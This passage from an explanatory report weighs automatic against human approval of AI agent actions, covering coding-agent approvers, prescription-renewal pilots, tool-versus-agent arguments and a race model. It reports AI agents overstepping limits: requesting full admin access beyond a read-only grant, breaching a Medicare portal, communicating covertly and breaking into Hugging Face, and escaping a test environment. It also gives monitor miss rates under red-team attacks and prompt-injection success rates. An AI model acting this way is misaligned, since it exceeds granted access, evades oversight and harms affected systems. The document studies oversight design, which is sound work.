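The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs. Nobody would lose anything if a command deleted the files, and some testers may have approved it for that reason. A developer with a year's work in the folder would have more reason to read the request. On the other hand, people who know they're being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

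Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells the product, designed the automatic check, and published the comparison to justify a decision it had already made. The check is meant to block "clearly dangerous" commands, so it may perform better on those than on the ambiguous actions that cause trouble in ordinary work.

Still, developers would have to catch dangerous commands about six and a half times as often as the testers did to match auto mode. The artificial setting could easily account for a factor of two or three, but it would be surprising if it accounted for the whole gap. The study is good evidence that the automatic check beats a typical user clicking through requests, but it doesn't show how the check compares with a careful expert.

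An earlier test is more relevant to that question. In March, auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions, or about nine of 52 real cases that Anthropic had collected from internal sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Some attentive people had therefore caught actions in real work of the kind that auto mode would have allowed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually.

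For its August announcement, Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

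That comparison is limited because it leaves out how many sessions of each kind the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and the ranking would reverse. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Automatic approval looks less effective in outside tests, though they did not directly test what customers use. Wu and colleagues found that coding tasks ended in harm 14.8% of the time with Claude Code's auto mode and 19.7% of the time with no approver, a reduction of only a quarter. With CAPER the rate was 6.7%. Their tasks were deliberately difficult, the agent without an approver ran in different software, and the automatic check used an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own. The experiment is therefore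 better evidence about the general design than about Anthropic's product. It does show that the 89% success rate on obviously dangerous commands can't be assumed to hold for harder ones. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that Anthropic worked with, tested auto mode against attacks it had devised. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

OpenAI published similar figures for its own product but didn't compare them with figures for people. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far in trying to help.

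### Users, rivals and safety

The strongest evidence for why the companies acted is that users were already avoiding approval requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and many of the rules permitted almost anything. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because tiresome requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing every check.

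Trębacz and colleagues describe the same pressure at OpenAI, where frustrated users switched to Full Access or wrote overly permissive rules. OpenAI had made a similar point, that "a system that is slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed," to explain why it accepted that its automatic code reviewer would miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Bypassing checks limits how many dangerous commands manual approval can stop. If a quarter of sessions have no checks and dangerous commands are spread evenly across them all, perfect approvers in the other sessions would stop only 75% of those commands, less than the 89% auto mode caught in the experiment. The real limit may be higher, since some people bypass checks only inside a sandbox, where little can go wrong. Some users will also keep bypassing checks when auto mode is the default.

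The companies built the bypass, so they could have made it harder to use, or removed it if they wanted human approval badly enough. That would have annoyed many of their most active users, some of whom might have left for a competitor. User pressure is well documented, but the loss of customers is a guess, because neither company's account of the change mentions a customer who switched supplier over permission requests. The customers that Anthropic names changed a setting and kept the product. Adobe runs auto mode to build and check its pricing pages, Garner Health made it the default for 550 employees, and Nuro uses it for overnight research.

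The evidence for rivalry is mainly timing, and it is weak. OpenAI released Auto-review a month after Anthropic introduced auto mode. On 7 August, the day Anthropic announced its new default, *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) described a Codex release with an "approve for me" option. But OpenAI had probably started work on Auto-review before Anthropic announced auto mode, since it had evaluated Auto-review on sessions from March, and by the end of April the feature already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside the company. Two companies with the same problem could easily reach the same solution independently.

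Anthropic's August announcement does show that it had its competitor in mind. The company had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious outside content could misdirect each product's agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The comparison is little evidence of how well the approvers work, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models with no automatic check. Nearly all of the gap came from the underlying models, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. Auto-review cut the success rate against OpenAI's model from 19.03% to 5.83%, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

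A comparison like this is advertising based on safety. If customers choose an agent partly because its automatic check works better, competition could improve the checks while reducing the number of decisions people make. It could equally encourage each company to choose tests that favour its own product.

Safety was probably a real motive too. In March, when Anthropic thought auto mode was worse than careful human review, it offered the mode only as an option, mainly for people who would otherwise have skipped every check. It changed the default after collecting evidence that the check did better than the average user. Anthropic also gives examples of actions the check stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried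 to set up full administrative control.

We can't tell from the safety evidence how much safety mattered, though, because automatic approval was also more convenient. Anthropic says auto mode makes its newer models "more practical to leave running for hours", which is good for a company that sells long-running agents whether or not it has rivals. We could learn more from a case where automatic approval saved time but was clearly less safe than what users were doing before. The second stage of Anthropic's check, which trades some safety for fewer interruptions, is a small example.

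On this evidence, users' impatience with approval requests was probably the main reason for the change, and the catch rates made the decision easier to defend. Competition may have affected the timing.

### What critics and the companies advise

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, objected to auto mode when it first appeared, arguing in March that AI-based checks are inherently unpredictable. He said he would trust a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections far more. A sandbox blocks a forbidden connection every time, while a model may give different answers to the same request.

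By August, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it had allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's results. He preferred to keep agents away from any data or tools that could do harm if someone misdirected the agents. This would reduce the need for approval of any kind but, like a sandbox, would rule out tasks such as booking a hotel.

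Both companies say their automatic approval systems have limits. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI says Auto-review does not guarantee security and should complement, not replace, a well-designed sandbox and monitoring. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review was not meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. They hope agents will one day deserve the same permissions as employees, but say they do not yet.

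*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) questions the approach, arguing that people oversee agents badly because developers have designed the job badly. Users have to pursue their own goals, follow a rapid stream of technical detail and answer requests whenever the agent makes them. As the agent does more of the work, they also gradually lose the skills needed to judge it. The paper doesn't test auto mode, but if its argument is right, the 13.6% figure may show how people perform with a poor interface, and a better one might have raised it.

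One proposal would change the approver's job in many ways. Users could write down their own view before seeing what the agent recommends, or review a finished batch of related actions together. Organisations could give approvers breaks, rotate them between tasks, and stop rewarding them for speed. They could also plant known errors among the requests to check whether an approver is still paying attention. Anthropic did almost exactly this in its experiment, but used the result as a reason to replace the approver. Under the proposal, a missed error would be a reason to give the approver a rest or more training.

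Most of these measures slow down each approval, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike them. Applying them to every action would make strict approval even less practical. If a person spent a minute reviewing each of the 200 actions in the Lisbon trip, the reviews alone would take more than three hours.

Careful human reviews become practical when a second model handles the routine cases. In OpenAI's snapshot, answering all 720 requests at ten seconds each would take a person two hours. Spending five minutes on each of the three requests that Auto-review left for a person would take 15 minutes. That person would be less tired and could investigate properly, but would have seen very little of the preceding work and might lack the knowledge to judge the hardest cases. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want approvers to practise the underlying task regularly without AI.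 For a programmer who supervises agents, that means setting aside time to write code by hand, in addition to the time spent answering requests.

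## Organisations that keep or restore human approval

Many organisations that use agents for work such as preparing insurance requests or answering customers still have a person step in every few actions, while others are loosening approval.

### Agents that stop within ten steps

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025), which surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. Its main survey results cover the 86 agents that were already in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 respondents in this group who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

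This differs from strict approval because a step may only read something, and the person who steps in may be giving a new instruction rather than approving an action. An agent could also cause several side effects within ten steps. But the limit is tight compared with coding at Anthropic at about the same time, where the longest unbroken run in a session averaged 21 actions.

Some of the interviewed teams came closer to strict approval. In one system, the agent recommends how to fix a fault in running software and an engineer carries out the fix. Agents that deal with customers often need a person's approval at critical steps. In 16 of the 20 systems, developers had fixed the order of steps in advance. The agent that prepares insurance requests, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely,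 and that agent ran in a sandbox.

Delay rarely matters to these teams. Only five of the 20 systems, including voice agents, have to respond in real time. The other 15 can work in the background, and some process requests in hourly or overnight batches. The teams said that agents that take minutes still finish about ten times faster than people.

An agent can save time even when a person must approve its work. Suppose an employee needs 50 minutes to prepare an insurance request and an agent needs five. If the request then waits 15 minutes for an approver, who spends five minutes reviewing it, the job takes 25 minutes, half as long as by hand, and uses five minutes of someone's attention instead of 50. If the request needed ten such approvals, the reviews alone would take as long as doing the job by hand.

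Developers seem to limit their agents mainly because the agents make mistakes. In the survey, 38% named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. If so, the limits may loosen as agents improve. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice, but they finished collecting data in November 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. They also recruited participants largely through their own professional networks and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study shows that many organisations kept people closely involved in 2025, but it can't show a trend.

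### A fall from 75% to 56%

The technology news site VentureBeat has asked companies several times about approval for changes to production, the live systems that customers or staff rely on. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports the results for companies that use autonomous agents.

| Answer | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some production changes without human review, or are building towards it | 75% | 56% |
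| The same, among people with the final say on AI purchases | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at companies with autonomous agents. For a random sample of 118, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. But VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the true uncertainty is larger.

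People with the final say on purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of August's. This change can't explain the fall, because in both months they were more willing than other respondents to drop human review. Their larger share should have raised the August figure.

The two groups probably differed in other ways. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the same two surveys, and it is unlikely that over a quarter of companies adopted them within a month. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that two-thirds of companies allowed or planned unreviewed changes in an earlier survey of 157 companies, which *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* dates to June. The share therefore went from 66% to 75% to 56% in three months, which looks more like variation between samples than a steady decline.

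The headline figure also includes companies' plans as well as their current practice. In August, 32% already exempted specific low-risk agents or changes from review, and another 24% were building towards doing so. Companies can abandon a plan in a month much more easily than they can rebuild a working system, so the surveys are weak evidence that companies restored approval they had removed. They are better evidence that a large minority doesn't intend to remove approval.

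### Incidents, liability and audits

Recent incidents have given companies reason to worry about AI agents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) describes a July incident in which about 1,200 instances of an OpenAI system found an unauthorised way to communicate and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI took three days to realise that its agents were responsible.

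Bolling, who runs an investor-relations technology company, uses such cases to argue for putting people at chosen points in a workflow. But approval would have helped at Hugging Face only if something outside the agents had blocked every unapproved connection.

Smaller failures may influence companies more. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents at companies that test agents before release said at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer within the past year. Plumb notes that the survey can't show what made companies more cautious, but such failures would give them good reason to distrust automatic checks.

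Liability is another reason to keep an approver, just as it gives stockbrokers a reason to check orders. Who is liable is less clear when an AI system makes a medical decision. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled the question, mostly because it has not been brought before them. A company unsure who is liable may prefer to have a doctor sign each decision. Insurance could weaken that preference, and Doctronic, the company Mello was discussing, says it has a malpractice policy for its AI.

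Banks and payment companies also expect auditors to ask who allowed an action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the payments company Stripe, which each week merges more than 1,300 pull requests written by agents, after human review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 217 hours a week, the work of five or six full-time employees, which a large company can easily afford. Regulators do not always add to the pressure to keep human approval. In April 2026 the US federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk, which the paper says left a gap in supervisory expectations.

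### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a general duty of human oversight for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, avoid relying on it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

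Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks, the setting and the system's autonomy. It doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action, so a person who monitors the system and can stop it may be enough. The main exception is the identification of people at a distance, for example by face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt some police, border, migration and asylum uses. This is close to strict approval with two approvers, but the second check adds little if both people see the situation in the same way.

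Most coding agents and personal assistants fall outside the high-risk class, and the duty isn't yet in force for the systems inside it. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Some companies may be keeping approval in preparation for these rules.

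### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing how far AI can take over prescription renewals from doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. A licensed clinician must have already prescribed the drug. The system can extend the prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance.

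A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If a renewal seems appropriate, it prepares an order for the pharmacy. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also request a doctor's review.

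The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Only Phase One requires a doctor's approval, and the signed agreement sets the limit at 250 patients in total. Medical Economics (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so that rule would require at least 2,250 reviews in advance.

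Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 and was still in Phase One seven months later, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, and its first 12 months ended in late October. Two weeks earlier, Bruce (2026) listed the pilot in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* alongside three others, run by Legion, Nolla and August.

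### What the doctors' reviews found

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information, and a second doctor then looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate 97% of the time. The system sent the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

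Doctronic's agreement lists how often its system agrees with doctors as a performance measure but sets no minimum. For Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce requires the system to agree with doctors in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short. But these thresholds may be higher than the rate at which doctors agree with one another. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's presentation to its medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with one another.

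A trial of 250 patients is also too small to reveal rare dangers. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm someone, and each patient has one renewal. The first 250 patients would have a 78% chance of including no such case, and the first 1,250 would have a 29% chance. In Phase Three, 10,000 renewals would contain about ten harmful ones. A 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance. By the time the sample was reviewed, the patients could already have the drugs.

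Having a doctor approve every renewal is costly, though the delay is acceptable because a patient with a week's tablets left can wait a day. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, which it says covers identity checks and medical records. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, a two-minute review would add another $4. At that pace, a doctor could approve 240 renewals in an eight-hour day, or cover 2,400 to 4,800 by reviewing only 5–10% of them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Perrone that he hopes AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients, which they couldn't do while approving every renewal.

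The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objects to treating renewals as routine, arguing that each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and possible interactions. The board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. In April, 11 of the 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot.

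The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was safe to continue because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. The doctors' approval therefore helped to keep the pilot running, although it is temporary and the programme is meant to work without it. The state has since removed at least one drug from the list, started an independent evaluation and set up a working group with the board. In a status note published about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits.

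Utah has moved more cautiously than Doctronic expected, with doctors still approving renewals months after the launch. But the state is considering about 40 more pilot proposals, and Mello warns that AI's role in healthcare can quickly grow beyond what people first agreed to. Companies that accept a phased agreement will have good reason to press for the later phases, which bring most of the savings.

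### Approval that exists only on paper

An organisation can require approval for every action and still have nobody who really decides. If the approver is there mainly to satisfy an auditor or take the blame, a quick click serves that purpose as well as a careful review. In a working draft, Hsu and colleagues propose a way for financial firms to detect when this happens. The draft sorts agents into five tiers of autonomy. In T2, a person approves every material action, while in T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

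The draft classifies an agent as T3 if the approval log shows people accepting everything by reflex, even if the agent's software is set to prompt for permission each time. The bank would then have to tell its board and regulators that the agent effectively runs without approval.

The draft suggests several kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead if a bank relies on it alone.

| Evidence | Sign of real approval | How it can mislead |
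|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each request | Complicated requests take longer | The approver may have been doing something else |
| Share of proposals edited or rejected | Approvers sometimes change or refuse them | A very reliable agent gives them little to refuse |
| What the request displays | It names the account or file and the consequences | The approver may not read it |
| Planted errors | Approvers catch most of them | Approvers may learn to recognise them |

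Planted errors are the most direct test. The bank occasionally inserts a proposal that is clearly wrong, such as a payment to the wrong account, and software blocks it if the approver says yes.

A bank could find a serious problem with only a few planted errors. Given ten, an approver who catches 80% of errors would almost always catch at least four, while one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, would catch that many less than 4% of the time. If the approver handles 200 requests a day and one in 100 is planted, the test takes five working days. The bank would need far longer to tell an approver who catches 80% from one who catches 90%.

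By these measures, the doctors in Utah seem to be checking the renewals they approve. They asked for more information on about 9% of the recommended renewals and criticised the system for being too cautious, which people who simply clicked "approve" would not do. But they work with Doctronic, which benefits if its system performs well. The independent evaluators could test the reviews further by planting a renewal with a dangerous drug interaction and timing the doctors on ordinary cases.

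An organisation that finds its approvers approving requests reflexively can send them fewer, so that they have time to read each one. It can also replace approval with stricter limits built into the system. Hsu and colleagues note that an agent with no approver, but with limits and a tested way of stopping safely, may be safer than one that depends on an inattentive person. Card-fraud software already works this way, approving or declining payments within milliseconds under rules that people set beforehand.

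## AI that only advises, and the argument that it would lose

Banks, doctors and engineers who still approve AI systems' actions mostly do so because the systems make mistakes or because somebody has to be responsible for the result. Some researchers have proposed a more permanent restriction, under which AI would only answer questions and people would take the actions, however capable the AI became. Critics reply that people who relied on such systems would lose to competitors whose AI can act.

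### A route planner that never drives

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his main example, Google Maps. It is far better than he is at planning routes, but it only shows him the results, and he can choose another route or ignore the advice.

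*Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky's critique, quotes his definitions of tool and agent AI. Both kinds first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then describes that action and its likely effects to a person, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, and expected very capable AI to work the same way.

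A tool is more restricted than an agent under strict approval, because the person has to carry out each action as well as allow it. For the Lisbon trip, a tool would recommend flights, a hotel and a restaurant, and the traveller would make the ten payments, reservations and messages by hand. At two minutes each, these would take 20 minutes, while approving all ten would take less than two. The traveller still saves half of the 40 minutes needed to book everything alone.

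*Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal of this design with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI might find two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. A person who reads both before either is carried out can reject the first.

The safeguard works only if the description reveals the harm. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's objection that a summary of a plan may leave out the drawback people care about or present the plan in its most attractive light. People who approve agents' commands have the same problem. Software can independently check the recipient and amount of a payment, but nobody has a comparable check for a plan to reorganise a hospital.

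### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals that direct its behaviour. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have very few ways to affect the world, and would be designed from the start to have no goals.

Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* generates possible explanations for the available data, and an *inference machine* uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If asked whether a new drug will lower blood pressure, it might give a probability of 70% and explain why. It would treat each question separately, with no lasting aims. Its training would reward only the single correct probability for each answer, given the world model, so it would have no room to choose answers for their effects. Bengio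 and colleagues acknowledge that real training can only approximate this.

A forecast can also influence the event it predicts. For example, voters might react to a predicted election result. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest having the system calculate what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence.

| | Tool AI | Scientist AI | Agent under strict approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | A recommended action | Probabilities and explanations | A proposed action |
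| Who carries out the action | A person | A person or another AI | The agent, after approval |
| Pursues a goal over many steps | No | No | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues propose that Scientist AI could help researchers, help people build more capable AI safely, and act as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would be an automatic approver that estimates the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

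The limit would have to be very low for long tasks. If each of the Lisbon trip's 200 actions had an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the trip would have an 18% chance of causing harm. Keeping the total below 1% would require a limit of about one in 20,000 per action.

In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to build the guardrail by adapting an existing AI model, which would make it similar to the automatic approvers in Codex and Claude Code. In the long term, they plan to train a new system from scratch, because they think models trained to imitate people or maximise rewards can learn to deceive.

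They also admit that someone could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask how to achieve a goal, follow the advice, report the result and ask again. A short program could do the same without the user. The design therefore can't prevent people from building agents if agents are more profitable, as Branwen's essay predicts.

### The argument from speed

Branwen argues that agents will beat tools in two ways, because they act faster and because acting makes them more intelligent. The first argument relies on *Amdahl's law*, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If people account for a share h of the total time, then

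greatest possible speed-up from a faster AI = 1 / h

In Branwen's example, a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so speeding up the program can at most double the speed of decisions. The owner gains more by removing the person as the AI improves.

This argument applies well to agents in 2026. If an agent spends 80% of a session waiting for a person, as agents used by Anthropic's employees reportedly did, an infinitely fast model would make the session only 1.25 times as fast. Eliminating the waits would make it five times as fast, and removing even half of them would make it about 1.7 times as fast.

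Branwen adds that people eventually contribute more errors than they catch. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human players once improved on the computer's choices. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers partly supports this, since the testers' approval added almost nothing to the automatic check. But a redundant approver does less harm than a chess player who overrules a better move, because an approver can only stop an action.

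Branwen's Knight Capital example is less convincing. He says the firm's losses are unsurprising because no high-speed trading firm could stay profitable with many people in the process. But Knight needed only an automatic limit on its positions, not more people.

Branwen's argument applies to people who approve and carry out actions, and is much weaker against approval by software. With an automatic approver that takes a few seconds, the Lisbon trip takes 32 minutes instead of 20, and most customers wouldn't choose an agent to save 12 minutes. When a task can wait, as prescription renewals can, even a human approver may be only a small disadvantage. Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

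### The argument from intelligence

Branwen considers his second argument more important. He argues that a system that can choose what to study, how long to think and which experiments to run will learn more than one that passively receives data.

Suppose a chemist wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a reaction starts. Testing every degree takes 999 tests. If the chemist tests 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, ten tests are enough. Branwen cites similar theoretical results for AI that chooses which examples to learn from.

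He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. Even then, it shows only that an agent can be as capable as a tool, not that it would be as safe. An agent that could stay inside its test environment may still leave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

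The choices that Branwen describes differ greatly in how much they would suffer from strict approval.

| What the AI chooses | Example from the essay | Effect of strict approval |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a question to focus on, and for how long | Translation programs that revisit important words | None, because nothing outside working memory changes |
| Which stored examples to learn from | Picking the most informative images | Little, if training runs in a sandbox |
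| How to design another model | Automatic search for better designs | Little, within an approved computing budget |
| What to try in the physical world | A robot arm learning to grip | A wait before each attempt |

Most of the gains in the essay come from the first three rows. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned from human games and then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. It made a huge number of choices, but they affected only simulated boards. OpenAI's 10,000 agents likewise worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in isolation. Both cases support Branwen's claim that acting makes AI more capable, but neither required unapproved actions in the outside world.

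For physical experiments, people can approve a round of tests at a time. The chemist could test nine temperatures at once, from 100 to 900 degrees, then nine within the right hundred-degree range, then nine within the right ten-degree range. This takes 27 tests instead of ten, but only three approvals. If each approval takes a day, the chemist has the answer in three days instead of ten. GPT-5's work with Ginkgo's robotic laboratory followed a similar pattern.

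In a related reply, Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilities are enough to design good experiments, so an AI can help with discovery without having goals. Defenders of advisory systems can also point out that language models gain much of their ability by learning to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no actions. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

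A model trained only to predict text may behave like an agent anyway, which is a harder problem for advisory systems. Branwen writes that he took this risk more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more agent-like as companies train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix a broken test.

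Approval rules and goal-free design therefore address different risks. A sandbox and an approver limit what an agent can do but leave its goals unchanged. Bengio and colleagues warn that even a sandboxed system can affect the world through the people who use it. Branwen's argument from intelligence suggests that the most capable systems will be agents. This is a serious challenge to Bengio and colleagues' proposal, but a much weaker one to requiring approval for actions that reach outside a sandbox.

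### A race between two companies

The pressure that Branwen describes also depends on what competitors do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

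A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The *enmity* e ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

To apply the model to approval, let s be the share of an agent's actions that an outside approver checks. Strict approval (s = 1) prevents every disaster but reduces speed by one point. Suppose µ is 2, e is 1, and there are two companies, A with a skill of 1.4 and B with a skill of 1.0.

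If both companies know these figures, strict approval doesn't last. It would give A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0, so B could take the lead by checking fewer than 60% of actions. A would then have to check fewer too. The process ends when A checks 40% of actions. A then wins with a score of 1.0, which B can't beat even with no approval, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

If each company knows only its own skill, it's better for each to check a share of actions equal to half its skill, so A checks 70% and B checks 50%. A still wins, but the chance of disaster falls to 30%.

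If neither company knows its own skill or its rival's, both keep strict approval. Checking 10% fewer actions would raise a company's chance of winning by five percentage points. It would also add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the company would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

Reducing enmity also helps. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and all skills known, A can check 80% of actions. If B lets A win, B's expected payoff is half of 80%, or 0.4. To win, B would have to check fewer than 40% of actions, which would put its expected payoff below 0.4, so it has no reason to compete harder.

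These are the general rules for n teams, where x is a team's skill, Δ is the winner's skill lead over the runner-up, and any result above 1 counts as 1.

no skills known: s = µ / (e × n)

own skill known: s = x / (e × n − e + 1)

all skills known: winner's s = Δ / e

The table shows the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible skill levels.

| Teams | Maximum skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | No skills known | Own skill known | All skills known |
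|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but there are exceptions. If µ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only low-skilled teams take risks in that case, and a low-skilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

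The first three rows also show what happens when approval gets faster. If a new approver takes half as long and catches as much, strict approval takes away half a point instead of one, which has the same effect as doubling µ. With two teams that know their own skill, halving the delay reduces the risk from 67% to 33%, and halving it again reduces the risk to 8%. Companies skip fewer checks because they gain less from skipping them. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

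### When the looser product harms its own customers

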